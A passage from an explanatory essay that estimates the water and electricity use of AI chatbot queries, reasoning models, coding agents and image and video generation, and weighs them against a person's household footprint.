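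Including dams also reverses some judgements about which places are best. The carbon footprint of electricity is 77 per cent below the world average in Brazil and about 90 per cent below it in Sweden. Sweden also has the lowest emissions per request in Berget AI's comparison, but with dams counted it is among the worst places on the UN University's measure of water. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the carbon and water intensity of Virginia's grid over five days in April 2022. Wind and solar power emit little carbon and need almost no water to run.

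Aczel and colleagues assume that a ChatGPT text prompt uses 0.42 Wh, which comes to about 4 millilitres of water. Their rate of water per kilowatt-hour is more than twice Li and colleagues', but they assume about a tenth of the electricity, so they get a quarter of the water per reply. Aczel and colleagues' figure of 29 millilitres is for generating an image, though Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030* applied it to a text prompt.

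### Consumption and withdrawal

All the figures so far are for water consumption. Counting withdrawal instead changes the data centre's figure only slightly but greatly increases the power plant's.

Google consumes 80 per cent of the water it withdraws, so its 0.26 millilitres of consumption corresponds to about 0.33 millilitres of withdrawal. American power plants withdraw 14 times as much water as they consume, because many take in river water, warm it slightly and return nearly all of it. Li and colleagues take their withdrawal figure of 43.8 litres per kWh from the US Energy Information Administration. They also mention a World Resources Institute figure of 386 litres per kWh, which is higher because it includes hydropower and so counts water that passes through turbines and flows on down the river.

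At these rates, generating 0.3 Wh of American electricity consumes 0.9 millilitres of water and withdraws 13 millilitres, or 116 if hydropower is counted. The last figure would amount to a half-litre bottle for every four or five queries, although people downstream could still use almost all of that water.

Withdrawal matters in some places, since a plant that needs a large flow must have it available even in a drought. But a withdrawal figure is misleading when a reader takes it to mean water used up. Li and colleagues forecast that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. They fairly compare the withdrawal forecast with the annual withdrawals of Denmark and the United Kingdom. Comparing it with the water people drink or crops absorb would overstate AI's use about elevenfold.

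### What the companies have published

Google calculates its 0.26 millilitres by subtracting 0.02 Wh of building overhead from the median prompt's 0.24 Wh, then multiplying by its average WUE of 1.15 litres per kWh. These rounded inputs give 0.25 millilitres.

Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.000085 gallons of water, or 0.32 millilitres. Dividing that by the 0.34 Wh per query in the same blog post gives 0.95 litres per kWh, a plausible rate for cooling at an ordinary data centre but less than a third of the water American power plants consume per kilowatt-hour. His figure therefore almost certainly leaves out the water used by power plants, although the post didn't specify.

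In September 2026, Altman compared the water used by 38,000 ChatGPT queries with that used by an almond. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*, he made the comparison from memory in a podcast interview and called it "total true water accounting", so it is supposed to cover more than cooling. At the earlier figure of 0.32 millilitres each, 38,000 queries use about 12 litres. If the comparison relies on that figure, it covers only cooling, and adding the water used by American power plants would bring the total to about 53 litres. For 0.32 millilitres to be the full total at the US average, a query would have to use less than 0.1 Wh. That is possible for a small model, but OpenAI hasn't published such a figure.

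Microsoft's range of 0 to 0.067 millilitres comes from a company summary of the study by Oviedo and colleagues. Microsoft describes its assumptions as conservative, but the summary doesn't state how many litres of water it assumes per kilowatt-hour. Li and colleagues use 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour for Microsoft's American data centres. At that rate, a query at the top of Oviedo and colleagues' electricity range, 0.60 Wh, would need about 0.3 millilitres for cooling, more than four times Microsoft's maximum. Microsoft may be assuming newer buildings. It says it is introducing data centres designed to use no water for cooling, which would explain the zero.

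Mistral's 45 millilitres is the only one of these figures that covers the model's life cycle. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) compare it with Google's 0.26 millilitres in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment for the German Informatics Society. They point out that Mistral counts direct and indirect water, while Google counts only what it uses on site. Making chips takes a lot of very pure water, and Li and colleagues say there is little data on how much.

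Without an electricity figure, nobody outside Mistral can tell how much of the 45 millilitres came from cooling, power plants or manufacturing. If it all came from cooling and power plants at 4.2 litres per kWh, a reply would need about 11 Wh. Mistral's carbon figure also implies 11 Wh if its electricity emitted 100 grams per kWh. The match might mean that a reply did use several watt-hours, but both calculations rest on assumed rates, and manufacturing could account for much of the water and carbon.

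Adding the US average for power plants makes the other three figures easier to compare.

| Company | Electricity per query | Published water | With American power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.16–0.60 Wh | 0–0.067 mL | 0.5–2 mL |
| Google | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | 1.0 mL |
| OpenAI (Altman) | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 mL | 1.4 mL |
| Mistral | not published | 45 mL | already included |

Based on the published figures, Microsoft appears to use at most about a quarter as much water as Google. When the water used by power plants is included, the two use about the same amount.

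### The argument over power-plant water

Shaolei Ren, one of Li's co-authors, objected to Google's figure soon after it appeared, telling The Verge, "They're just hiding the critical information," according to PC Gamer. De Vries-Gao said of the water figures, "You only see the tip of the iceberg, basically," according to Windows Central.

The arithmetic supports them on how much is left out. At the US average, power plants account for about 0.75 of the 1.0 millilitres that the median Gemini prompt consumes, so Google's figure omits about three quarters of the water. At the UN University's world average, it omits about 90 per cent. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that operators' water figures generally exclude the water used to generate their electricity, even though it can exceed the water used for cooling.

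Google also made an unfair comparison. Elsworth and colleagues describe 0.26 millilitres as orders of magnitude below previous estimates of 45 and 50 millilitres, but both of those include water used by power plants, which Google's figure leaves out, and the 50 is the top of Li and colleagues' range. Li and colleagues' American estimate is 2.2 millilitres if we count only cooling, about eight times Google's, and 17 times Google's if we include power plants in both. Google's figure is still much lower, mainly because Google measured far less electricity use than Li and colleagues assumed.

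According to TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses*, Google responded that its figures represent the average user's experience. That addresses whether the median prompt is typical, but doesn't explain the missing water. Elsworth and colleagues say they left it out because they count what is under Google's operational control. By that rule they should also have left out the carbon dioxide from power plants, which Google doesn't control either.

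Their reason for counting water consumption rather than withdrawal is better. They say consumption best represents the effect on local water. Cooling water often comes from a town's drinking supply. In 2021, according to Li and colleagues, about 90 per cent of the water that Google's own American data centres consumed was drinkable. Power plants are often far away and many draw on rivers or the sea, so adding their water to the cooling water gives a total that is little use for judging shortages in any one place. It makes sense to report the two separately, and Google could have published both figures.

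Leaving out power plants can also make a data centre look better when it has only moved its water use elsewhere. Google plans to use air cooling at new sites in areas of high water stress and expects its WUE there to approach zero. Air cooling usually needs more electricity. Suppose it raises a site's PUE from 1.1 to 1.3 and saves 1.15 litres of cooling water per kWh. At the US average, generating the extra electricity consumes 0.6 litres, so the site still saves about half a litre. At the UN University's world average, it consumes 2 litres, so total water use rises. The change can still be worthwhile where local water is scarce, but a WUE of zero would leave out the extra water used at power plants.

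*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* concludes that governments should target cooling systems and power generation rather than the AI work itself, because two data centres doing identical work can have very different water footprints. This is a good argument about where to save water, but it applies less well to comparisons between chatbots, because a chatbot that uses ten times the electricity in the same building also uses ten times the water.

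In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, the blogger Masley objected to The Verge's coverage, arguing that many people already believe chatbot prompts add a lot to their personal water use and that a headline about missing data would reinforce that belief. Both complaints are reasonable. Google left out most of the water, but the median prompt still consumes about a millilitre, or roughly twenty drops, when that water is included.

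A company could resolve most of the disagreement by publishing each site's electricity use, its cooling water use, and the water intensity of the grid that supplies it. Becker reports that AI companies are fighting legislation in California that would make them disclose their water use.

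## Does the small figure hold for reasoning models, agents, images and video?

The small figure holds for a short question to a free chatbot. In the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a 100-word message uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. But free chatbots do little "thinking" before they answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and an agent may call a model dozens of times to carry out one instruction. Such requests can use from several watt-hours to several hundred, and the estimates for them are much less certain than the 0.3 Wh estimate for a typical query.

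### Long hidden working

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, work through a problem in writing before they reply. The user usually sees little of this text, but the chip generates it one token at a time, like the visible answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of working and a 200-word reply, the query uses about as much energy as a reply of nearly 4,000 words. Epoch AI's calculation for GPT-4o gives about 3 Wh with 5,000 tokens instead of 500.

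The energy per token also rises as the text gets longer, because the chip has to read back all the earlier text for each new token. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues used their formula to estimate this effect for a small Qwen model solving competition mathematics problems. Writing 11,896 tokens instead of 2,048, or 5.8 times as many, took 25 times as much energy. Accuracy rose from 3 to 46 per cent, but accuracy per joule peaked at about 4,000 tokens. The formula describes one chip running a small model, so the increase may be less steep in a large commercial system.

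Oviedo and colleagues simulated long queries with the same three large models they used to estimate 0.31 Wh for a typical query, but raised the median reply from 300 to 5,000 tokens. The median energy rose to 3.91 Wh, about 13 times that of a typical query, and half of the long queries used between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. They describe these queries as 15 times as long as typical ones, although the median reply is nearly 17 times as long.

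Energy use rose slightly less than reply length, whereas Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' formula predicts that it rises more. Oviedo and colleagues hold the servers' speed constant, so their figure is probably too low for very long replies.

Measurements support a figure of several watt-hours. The ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 7.45 Wh for the median DeepSeek-R1 query on Nvidia's B200 chips, with replies averaging 11,287 tokens. Scaling that down in proportion to 5,000 tokens gives 3.3 Wh, not counting the rest of the server or the cooling. Oviedo and colleagues multiply the 7.45 Wh by 2.8 to estimate what the older H100 would use. The result, 20.9 Wh, is near the top of their own range for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 to 21.7 Wh.

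### How a few long queries change the average

Suppose 90 per cent of queries are ordinary ones at 0.31 Wh and 10 per cent are long ones at 3.91 Wh. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.31 + 0.1 \times 3.91 = 0.28 + 0.39 = 0.67\ \text{Wh}$$

This average is more than twice the typical figure, and the 10 per cent of queries that are long use 58 per cent of the electricity. The middle query is still an ordinary one, so the median would stay below 0.4 Wh. A company could truthfully publish that median while its average electricity use per query was twice as high.

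At 0.67 Wh each, a billion queries a day would use 0.67 GWh. Oviedo and colleagues get 1.7 GWh for the same 90/10 mixture. Part of the difference is their factor of 1.31 for electricity used outside the busy servers, which raises 0.67 GWh to 0.88 GWh. The rest is because 0.31 and 3.91 are medians, and the average in each group is higher. For example, they draw reply lengths for ordinary queries from a distribution with a median of 300 tokens but an average of about 430.

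We can work backwards from their totals to find the averages they imply:

| Wh per query | Using medians | Implied by the published totals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Long query | 3.91 | about 8 |
| 90/10 mixture | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Mixture with the factor of 1.31 | 0.88 | 1.7 |

0.67 Wh is too low as an estimate of the mean. For estimating the load these queries put on the grid, 1.7 Wh is a better figure, more than five times the headline 0.31 Wh.

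The 10 per cent is an assumption that Oviedo and colleagues chose so that long queries would account for about half of all tokens, as they do on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Many of OpenRouter's customers are software developers, so long queries may be less common among ordinary ChatGPT users. The simple mixture would average 0.38 Wh per query if 2 per cent of queries were long, and 1.4 Wh if 30 per cent were. Oviedo and colleagues also expect better models, software and chips to cut the daily total for the 90/10 mixture to 0.8 GWh, about what a billion ordinary queries use now.

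### Estimates from response time

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) report much higher figures in *How Hungry is AI?*, which estimates the energy use of 30 commercial models from public data on how fast they reply. They multiplied the time a reply takes by the power they assumed it used. For the largest models, they assumed that a server with eight H100-class chips handles eight queries at a time, so each query accounts for an eighth of the server's power. With their other assumptions, this comes to about 730 watts per query, including cooling.

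| Model | 100 tokens in, 300 out | 10,000 tokens in, 1,500 out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.10 Wh | 0.45 Wh |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | 1.8 Wh |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 3.5 Wh | 17 Wh |
| o3 | 7.0 Wh | 39 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 Wh | 34 Wh |

At 730 watts, it takes two seconds to use 0.42 Wh and more than three minutes to use 39 Wh. The reasoning models' figures are high mostly because the models spend so long writing out their reasoning.

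The GPT-4o figure for a short query is close to the other estimates, but the reasoning figures are much less reliable. Jegham and colleagues inferred the batch of eight from how quickly services produce their first word, but Chung and colleagues found that one Qwen model could handle 128 long problem-solving sessions at once. If OpenAI served 64 people from each server at the same speed per person, the long o3 query would use about 5 Wh instead of 39.

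The method also overestimates the energy use of efficient services, because it treats the slower replies that come with larger batches as higher energy use. Jegham and colleagues put a 300-token reply from DeepSeek-V3 at 3.5 Wh, while the speeds that LMSYS reported for its own DeepSeek system imply about 0.055 Wh for a similar query. A real service would probably fall between the two. Their figures for reasoning models are best treated as upper estimates.

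The GPT-5 figures that circulated in August 2025 have the same weakness. The University of Rhode Island's AI lab again combined response times with assumed hardware power. According to Chang in Digitimes, it estimated an average of 18.35 Wh per GPT-5 query, compared with 2.12 Wh for GPT-4. At the same 730 watts, a reply would have to take about 90 seconds to use 18.35 Wh. 3DTested's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher* gives up to 40 Wh for a medium-sized reply and warns that the assumptions about hardware and usage may be inaccurate. The University of Rhode Island's *Dr. Hendawi's research spotlighted in The Guardian!* (2025) links the press coverage to Abdeltawab Hendawi, one of Jegham's co-authors.

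Shaolei Ren gave a lower figure for GPT-5's thinking mode, telling Chang's readers to expect it to use five to ten times the energy of a standard response. If a standard response uses Altman's 0.34 Wh, a thinking response would use 1.7 to 3.4 Wh, close to Oviedo and colleagues' median for long queries.

Multiplying 18.35 Wh by all 2.5 billion of ChatGPT's daily messages is also a mistake, because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to send easy questions to a faster model, so most messages need far less computing. The total would be 46 GWh a day, enough to keep about 1.8 million H100s busy. At the $2 an hour that Epoch AI used, those would rent for $87 million a day.

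### Coding agents

An agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as opening files and running commands, and then decide what to do next. Each step is a new call to the model that resends the whole conversation. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code loads about 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the user types anything, and that one message can lead to five or ten calls. In Couch's median session, five typed messages and 19 tool results added up to 592,439 tokens.

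Almost all of these tokens are text that the model has already processed and the operator has stored, or "cached". Nobody outside the companies knows how much energy the chip needs to reread it.

The assumption about cached text can change the energy estimate for a single call by a factor of more than 40. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical call with 153,355 cached tokens, 804 new ones and a reply of 389 tokens. It estimates that the call uses 0.7 Wh if the cached text takes no energy, 11.5 Wh if the chip has to reread it, and 30 Wh if the chip has to process all of it as new.

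Couch got per-token rates by starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 input tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, so Couch assumed that an output token also takes five times the energy:

$$\frac{40\ \text{Wh}}{0.1 + 5 \times 0.00053\ \text{million tokens}} \approx 390\ \text{Wh per million input tokens}$$

Output then takes 1,950 Wh per million tokens. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, and applying the same ratio to energy gives 39 Wh per million cached tokens. At these rates, Couch's median session used 41 Wh and the median working day 1,300 Wh, or about 4,000 ordinary queries. If all 592,439 tokens in the session had been new input, it would have used 231 Wh.

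Prices are only a weak guide to energy. Couch calls the result napkin math and deliberately used the most pessimistic of Epoch AI's three cases. But the same rates give about 7 Wh for Vartziotis and colleagues' typical call, fairly close to the 11.5 Wh they estimated from a physical model of the chip instead of prices.

Two other published estimates come from individual users' logs. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather counted 1,138 prompts he typed over eight weeks, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96 per cent of the tokens were cached text, and 0.4 per cent were output. The engineer whose work Vartziotis and colleagues studied used 0.99 billion tokens in ten weeks, 94.8 per cent of them cached.

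| Log | Energy for cached input | kWh per day |
|---|---|---|
| Couch, median working day | 10% of the rate for new input | 1.3 |
| The Climate Brink, average day | 1% of the rate for new input | 1.2 |
| | 10% | 3.0 |
| | 25% | 5.9 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, average working day | All input ignored | 0.19 |
| | Cached input free | 0.7 |
| | Cost of rereading it | 4.9 |
| | Same as new input | 8.9 |

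The last two rows of the Climate Brink estimate use the same logs, as do the last two for Vartziotis and colleagues, so the difference within each pair shows how much the result depends on the cached text. The lowest figure, 0.19 kWh, comes from EcoLogits, an open-source calculator that counts only output tokens, which works for a chat but misses most of what an agent does.

Even so, 4.9 kWh may be too high. Vartziotis and colleagues describe their results as at or towards the high end of the plausible range. They tested their formula on requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens, and these calls are hundreds of times longer. Varying only the size of Anthropic's models, between their lower and upper guesses, gives about 2 to 11 kWh a day. Rereading stored text makes up about 90 per cent of the computers' estimated energy. If reading from memory took only as much energy as it does on an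 H100 at full power, the total would fall by a factor of about three.

The estimates that include a cost for cached text mostly fall between 1 and 6 kWh per day of heavy use, or roughly 4,000 to 20,000 ordinary queries. All three people are unusually heavy users, so a typical office worker would use less. But the large share of cached text is not limited to them. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports about 480,000 input tokens per request for a company's use of Claude Opus, 99.3 per cent of them from the cache.

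Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's GPT-4o estimate, suggested that Couch roughly check his figure by scaling his own use up to all of Anthropic. Couch spends about $17.50 a day at Anthropic's prices, so his 1,300 Wh is about 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, Anthropic's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion at the time would imply an average of 85 megawatts for answering queries. Josh You's own estimate was more than 80 megawatts. The match is reassuring, but his figure is a minimum, so the true energy per dollar could be well above Couch's estimate.

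More general figures for agents are less well supported. According to The Climate Brink, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper by Bistline and colleagues at the carbon-accounting firm Watershed, gives 50 to 500 Wh for a task with 5 to 50 model calls, or about 10 Wh per call. They derived this range by multiplying a chatbot's energy use by a factor from AI Energy Score, which runs one query at a time. The range happens to include Hausfather's average of 150 Wh per typed prompt, but his median session used more, at about 600 Wh.

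Fast Company Middle East reported that Hausfather's median prompt used around 150 kilowatt-hours, or 600 times more than a chatbot query. Six hundred times 0.24 Wh is 144 Wh, so the article should have said watt-hours, which are a thousand times smaller. The 150 Wh is also a mean, not a median, since Hausfather divided 170 kWh by 1,138 prompts.

Users can reduce energy use by starting a new session for each task. In the engineer's log, the stored text that the model reread at each step grew more than fivefold over a session. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new session for every task would have cut the total from 248 to 97 kWh. That is the maximum saving, because the agent would sometimes have to find the same information again.

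### Images and video

Token counts are a poor guide to how much energy image and video generators use. Many start from random noise and refine the whole picture over many passes, so their energy use depends on the resolution, the number of passes and, for video, the number of frames.

Aczel and colleagues put a typical AI image at 2.9 Wh, roughly the energy of ten ordinary text queries. The figure comes from earlier work and matches the average from tests that Luccioni and two co-authors published in 2024. Those tests used open models on Nvidia's A100 chips, which were already a generation old by then. Newer chips need less energy for the same work, but newer image generators may be larger or make more detailed pictures, so we can't tell whether 2.9 Wh is now too high or too low. It's a fair order-of-magnitude figure for an image, but it isn't a measurement of ChatGPT or Gemini.

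The comparisons with text are less reliable. Aczel and colleagues say an image takes 60 times as much energy as a short text answer, which implies 0.05 Wh for the answer. Elsewhere they use 0.42 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt, which would mean an image takes only seven times as much. The first comparison is with a small open model and the second with a large commercial one.

A long, high-resolution video clip from a large model is estimated to use more than 415 Wh, as much as about 140 images or 1,400 text queries. This is the top of the estimated range, so it doesn't apply to every AI video. A shorter clip at a lower resolution would need much less.

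Even rare video requests could account for most of a service's average energy use per message. If one message in a thousand produced a 415 Wh clip and the rest used 0.3 Wh each, the mean would be about 0.7 Wh, while the median would stay at 0.3 Wh.

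## How large is one person's chatbot use beside the rest of their footprint?

An average American household uses about 28,000 Wh of electricity a day. Someone who sends a chatbot ten ordinary queries a day, at 0.3 Wh each, adds 3 Wh, or about 0.01 per cent. At the older figure of 3 Wh per query, the share is 0.1 per cent, and a hundred queries a day would be about 1 per cent.

Ten messages a day is more than most people send. In *Replies to criticisms of my posts on ChatGPT & the environment*, Masley divides ChatGPT's billion daily messages by its 400 million weekly users, which gives an average of 2.5 a day. The heaviest users he could find, on a forum for prompt enthusiasts, reported 100 to 300 a day.

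The percentage depends a little on which electricity total you use. An American household has about 2.5 people, so one person's share of its electricity is about 11,000 Wh a day, and ten queries are 0.03 per cent of that. Ritchie, in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, counts all the electricity a country generates per person, including what factories, offices and trains use. That comes to 12,000 Wh a day in Britain and about three times as much in the United States, so ten queries are 0.025 per cent of a Briton's share and about 0.01 per cent of an American's.

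For carbon, Masley works out a fuller figure in *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?* He raises the 0.3 Wh to 0.5 Wh to cover training. He then multiplies by 0.37 grams per Wh for the average American power plant, and by 1.48 because data centres there use dirtier electricity than average:

$$0.5\ \text{Wh} \times 0.37\ \text{g/Wh} \times 1.48 \approx 0.27\ \text{g}$$

Including emissions from making the chips, the total is 0.28 grams per query. An average American causes about 18 tons of greenhouse gas emissions a year, or 49 kilograms a day, so ten queries a day add roughly 0.006 per cent. Ritchie's first estimate was much higher, at 3 grams per query. At that rate, ten queries a day for a year would emit 11 kilograms, or 0.16 per cent of a Briton's annual 7 tonnes. With Google's figure of 0.03 grams per query, the year's total would be 110 grams.

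Masley puts water use at 2 millilitres per query, including water used by power plants, and an American's total water footprint at 1,600 litres a day. Ten queries are about 0.001 per cent of that. A stricter comparison is with the roughly 300 litres an American uses at home each day. Ten queries are 0.007 per cent of that, or 0.15 per cent at Mistral's figure of 45 millilitres per reply.

### How wrong would the estimate have to be?

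These percentages are rough. Luccioni told Science News, in *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, that a rigorous answer would have to be a range. The range matters to someone deciding whether to worry only if their decision would change somewhere within it.

Suppose chatbot use becomes worth thinking about at 1 per cent of a household's electricity use, or 280 Wh a day, and becomes a major item at 10 per cent, or 2,800 Wh a day. Dividing each threshold by the estimated chatbot use gives the factor by which the estimate would have to be too low for actual use to reach that threshold.

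| User | Estimated use per day | Error needed to reach 1% | Error needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 10 queries | 3 Wh | 93-fold | 930-fold |
| Heavy, 100 queries | 30 Wh | 9-fold | 93-fold |
| Very heavy, 300 queries | 90 Wh | 3-fold | 31-fold |
| Coding agents all day | 3,000 Wh | already above | already above |

Even with the largest error we have good reason to expect in the energy estimates, a light user's queries would use only a small share of the household's electricity. If all four inputs to Epoch AI's calculation were doubled, a query would use 4.7 Wh, and ten queries would use 0.17 per cent of the household's electricity. If all ten were long reasoning queries at 3.91 Wh each, the share would be 0.14 per cent.

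The heavy user's share would reach 1 per cent only if the estimate were nine times too low. The typical combined error is a factor of four, but in the worst case it is sixteen. A hundred reasoning queries a day would use 391 Wh, or 1.4 per cent. So the heavy user's share is probably well under 1 per cent, but it could be somewhat more.

A few very large requests can use as much energy as many small ones. Masley guesses that a "deep research" request, in which the model searches the web for several minutes and writes a long report, uses 30 Wh, though this figure is very uncertain. Ten of those a day would add about 1 per cent. He points out that one such report takes about half an hour to read, so few people would read ten a day.

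Someone who runs coding agents all day uses a noticeable amount of electricity. The Climate Brink estimates this use at 3.0 kWh a day, which is 11 per cent of a household's electricity. Its range of 1.2 to 5.9 kWh is 4 to 21 per cent. The central estimate would have to be eleven times too high for the share to fall to 1 per cent.

The same use is a smaller share of total emissions, because cars, flights, heating and food account for much of a person's footprint. In his analysis, Hausfather estimates that a year of it causes emissions of about 370 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is 2 per cent of an average American's emissions and about half of one economy return flight between San Francisco and New York. Couch, who also distinguishes chat from agent use, thinks people who use only chat interfaces are right to look elsewhere for savings, but that his own work with several agents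 at once needs a separate calculation.

### Adding the training

The 0.3 Wh figure leaves out the electricity used to train the model. Estimates for GPT-4 run from about 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours. If we spread that over a year of ChatGPT's traffic, at 2.5 billion queries a day, each query's share is small:

$$\frac{50\ \text{to}\ 70\ \text{GWh}}{2.5\ \text{billion} \times 365} \approx 0.05\ \text{to}\ 0.08\ \text{Wh}$$

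Including training raises the estimate from 0.3 Wh to at most 0.38 Wh. However, OpenAI has not published the training figure, and the calculation divides the energy used to train one model by the traffic of a later period, when other models were answering most of the queries. It also leaves out the electricity OpenAI used to train its many other models and to run experiments and failed training runs that never led to a product.

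Each query's share of training energy depends as much on the number of queries as on the total energy used in training. Masley first assumed that GPT-4 had answered about 200 billion prompts, then cut that to 50 billion in a list of corrections. With 50 GWh of training energy, the change raised each query's share from about 0.25 Wh to 1 Wh. He left open which number was right, because many other apps also used GPT-4. His later post on hidden costs used a different method. About 40 per cent of the electricity for AI in the United States goes to training, so he treated the 0.3 Wh used to answer a query as the other 60 per cent and got a total of 0.5 Wh. This avoids guessing at figures for any single model, but it assumes that chatbots have the same mix of training and use as other AI.

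Training would have to add nearly 28 Wh to every query to bring the light user, at ten queries a day, up to 1 per cent. Over a year of ChatGPT's traffic that is 25 TWh, enough to train 360 to 500 models like GPT-4. For the heavy user, at a hundred queries a day, 2.5 Wh per query would be enough, or 2.3 TWh a year. That is about 260 megawatts running all year, which a large AI company could well be using for research and training. Counting all research and training could therefore bring the heavy user to around 1 per cent, but the light user would stay near 0.1 per cent.

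Whether to count training depends on the question. GPT-4's training was finished before most people typed their first query, so one more query adds nothing to that training's footprint. But companies train the next model because people use the current one, so it's reasonable to assign users a share of training when estimating the footprint of the whole service.

### The case that individuals need not worry

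Andy Masley, who taught physics for seven years, wrote the best-known version of this argument, *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*. It assumed 3 Wh per query. He later added a note telling readers to treat ChatGPT as ten times as efficient as he had written, and his conclusion stayed the same. He also revised the figure in his shorter "cheat sheet" from 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh.

His main argument is that a large multiple of a tiny amount can still be tiny. A digital clock uses a million times as much power as an analogue watch, but nobody should choose the watch to help the climate. On this view, only the amount of energy a query uses matters, and the claim that it takes ten times the energy of a search leaves that out. At Washington, DC, electricity prices, a dollar would buy enough electricity for 19,600 queries.

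Masley also argues that worry about chatbots takes attention that climate campaigners need elsewhere. He imagines three people. Kate joins 500 others in a campaign that keeps a nuclear power plant open for ten more years, and her share of the saving is 70,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Bob goes vegan for a year and saves 0.4 tonnes. Freddy, who had been sending 300 prompts a day, stops for a year and saves 0.2 tonnes. At Masley's later figure of 0.28 grams per prompt, Freddy would save only 0.03 tonnes. Kate's figure depends on the campaign having saved the plant, but even a thousandth of it would far exceed the other two savings.

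A third argument is that reading chatbot replies leaves less time for driving or shopping. In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley calculates that a thousand replies of 100 words each would take six and a half hours to read, so anyone who read that many in a day would probably have a smaller total footprint than usual. This argument works well for chat because people can only read so fast, but it doesn't work for agents, which keep running whether or not anyone is reading.

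Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at Our World in Data, felt guilty about using chatbots until she worked through Masley's numbers. She concluded that daily questions are "a rounding error" on a person's electricity use, except for extreme power users and people who generate a lot of video. She also stressed that AI's total demand is a problem, even though one person's queries are not. In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, Ritchie (2025) repeated the sums with Google's measurement and reached the same conclusion. She thought any figure between 0.3 and 3 Wh was good enough for most people, because her advice would be the same across that range.

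Masley is less careful about the limits of the argument. He calls the numbers "completely clear and final", which is fair for a few dozen short questions a day but not for everything people now do through the same subscriptions. *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, July 2026) says it would take 200 to 1,000 prompts a day to raise a person's emissions and water use by 1 per cent, whereas Masley's earlier posts had given 1,000 or 2,000. Even at 200, ten queries a day would add only 0.05 per cent.

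### Objections and replies

Critics complain that the comparisons make chatbots look better than they should. Masley compared skipping 50,000 chatbot questions with giving up a car. Belshaw replied in *Oh I’m using more energy* that "these things are not equal", because people do some of them far more often than others. Joshi thinks someone who asks a chatbot for a square tile with some text on it should compare that with typing the words into PowerPoint, not with heating food.

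The choice of comparison can greatly change how large a query's energy use seems. Willison (2025) used an IEA estimate of 120 to 240 Wh for an hour of streaming and found that a 0.34 Wh query equals 5 to 10 seconds of Netflix. Masley told Bateman that a prompt might equal 10 to 20 minutes of Netflix. Even if his prompt used 2 Wh, an hour of Netflix would use only 6 to 12 Wh, which is too little to run a television or most laptops. His figure must leave out the screen, which the IEA's includes.

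The percentage of a household's electricity is a better test, because nobody has to pick a comparison that makes chatbot use look small. Critics can make faulty comparisons too. Belshaw cites a cost of 0.36 cents per query, seven times Masley's figure for 3 Wh of electricity. But 0.36 cents is also Patel and Ahmad's estimate of the whole cost of a ChatGPT reply, and most of that pays for chips.

Joshi's second objection is that chatbot queries are new demand, or replace something that used far less energy, such as a calculator. A comparison with watching television suggests that people use a chatbot instead of watching television, which often isn't true. But the household calculation already assumes the worst case, that queries replace nothing, and the light user still adds only 0.01 per cent.

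He also suspects that many replies appear without anyone asking for them, as when a search engine writes a summary above its results. A hundred of these a day at 0.3 Wh each would add 0.1 per cent to a person's footprint. That is still small, but advice about personal habits would do little to reduce it because the person didn't choose it.

Another objection is that small acts add up and encourage others. A commenter on Ritchie's article compared chatbots to fast fashion, where each purchase seems harmless but the industry does great damage. Masley answers that if chatbots account for a hundred-thousandth of each person's emissions, they also account for about a hundred-thousandth of everyone's combined. At 0.3 Wh each, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries use as much electricity as about 27,000 American households. At 1.7 Wh, the mean that Oviedo and colleagues' figures imply when a tenth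 of queries are long, they use as much as 150,000 households. Both totals are large, but they are spread across hundreds of millions of people.

To estimate how one person's use affects norms, Masley supposes that each new user persuades ten friends to start, and attributes all their queries to the first user. Each prompt then accounts for 2.8 grams of emissions, and it takes about 200 prompts a day to raise a person's emissions by 1 per cent. Masley stops there, but if each friend persuades ten more, the light user is responsible for the queries of 111 people, which use 333 Wh a day, or over 1 per cent of a household's electricity. This method counts the same electricity many times, because each friend is also held responsible for it, and it assumes that none of them would have started anyway. With hundreds of millions of people already using chatbots, one person's example probably makes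 much less difference than that.

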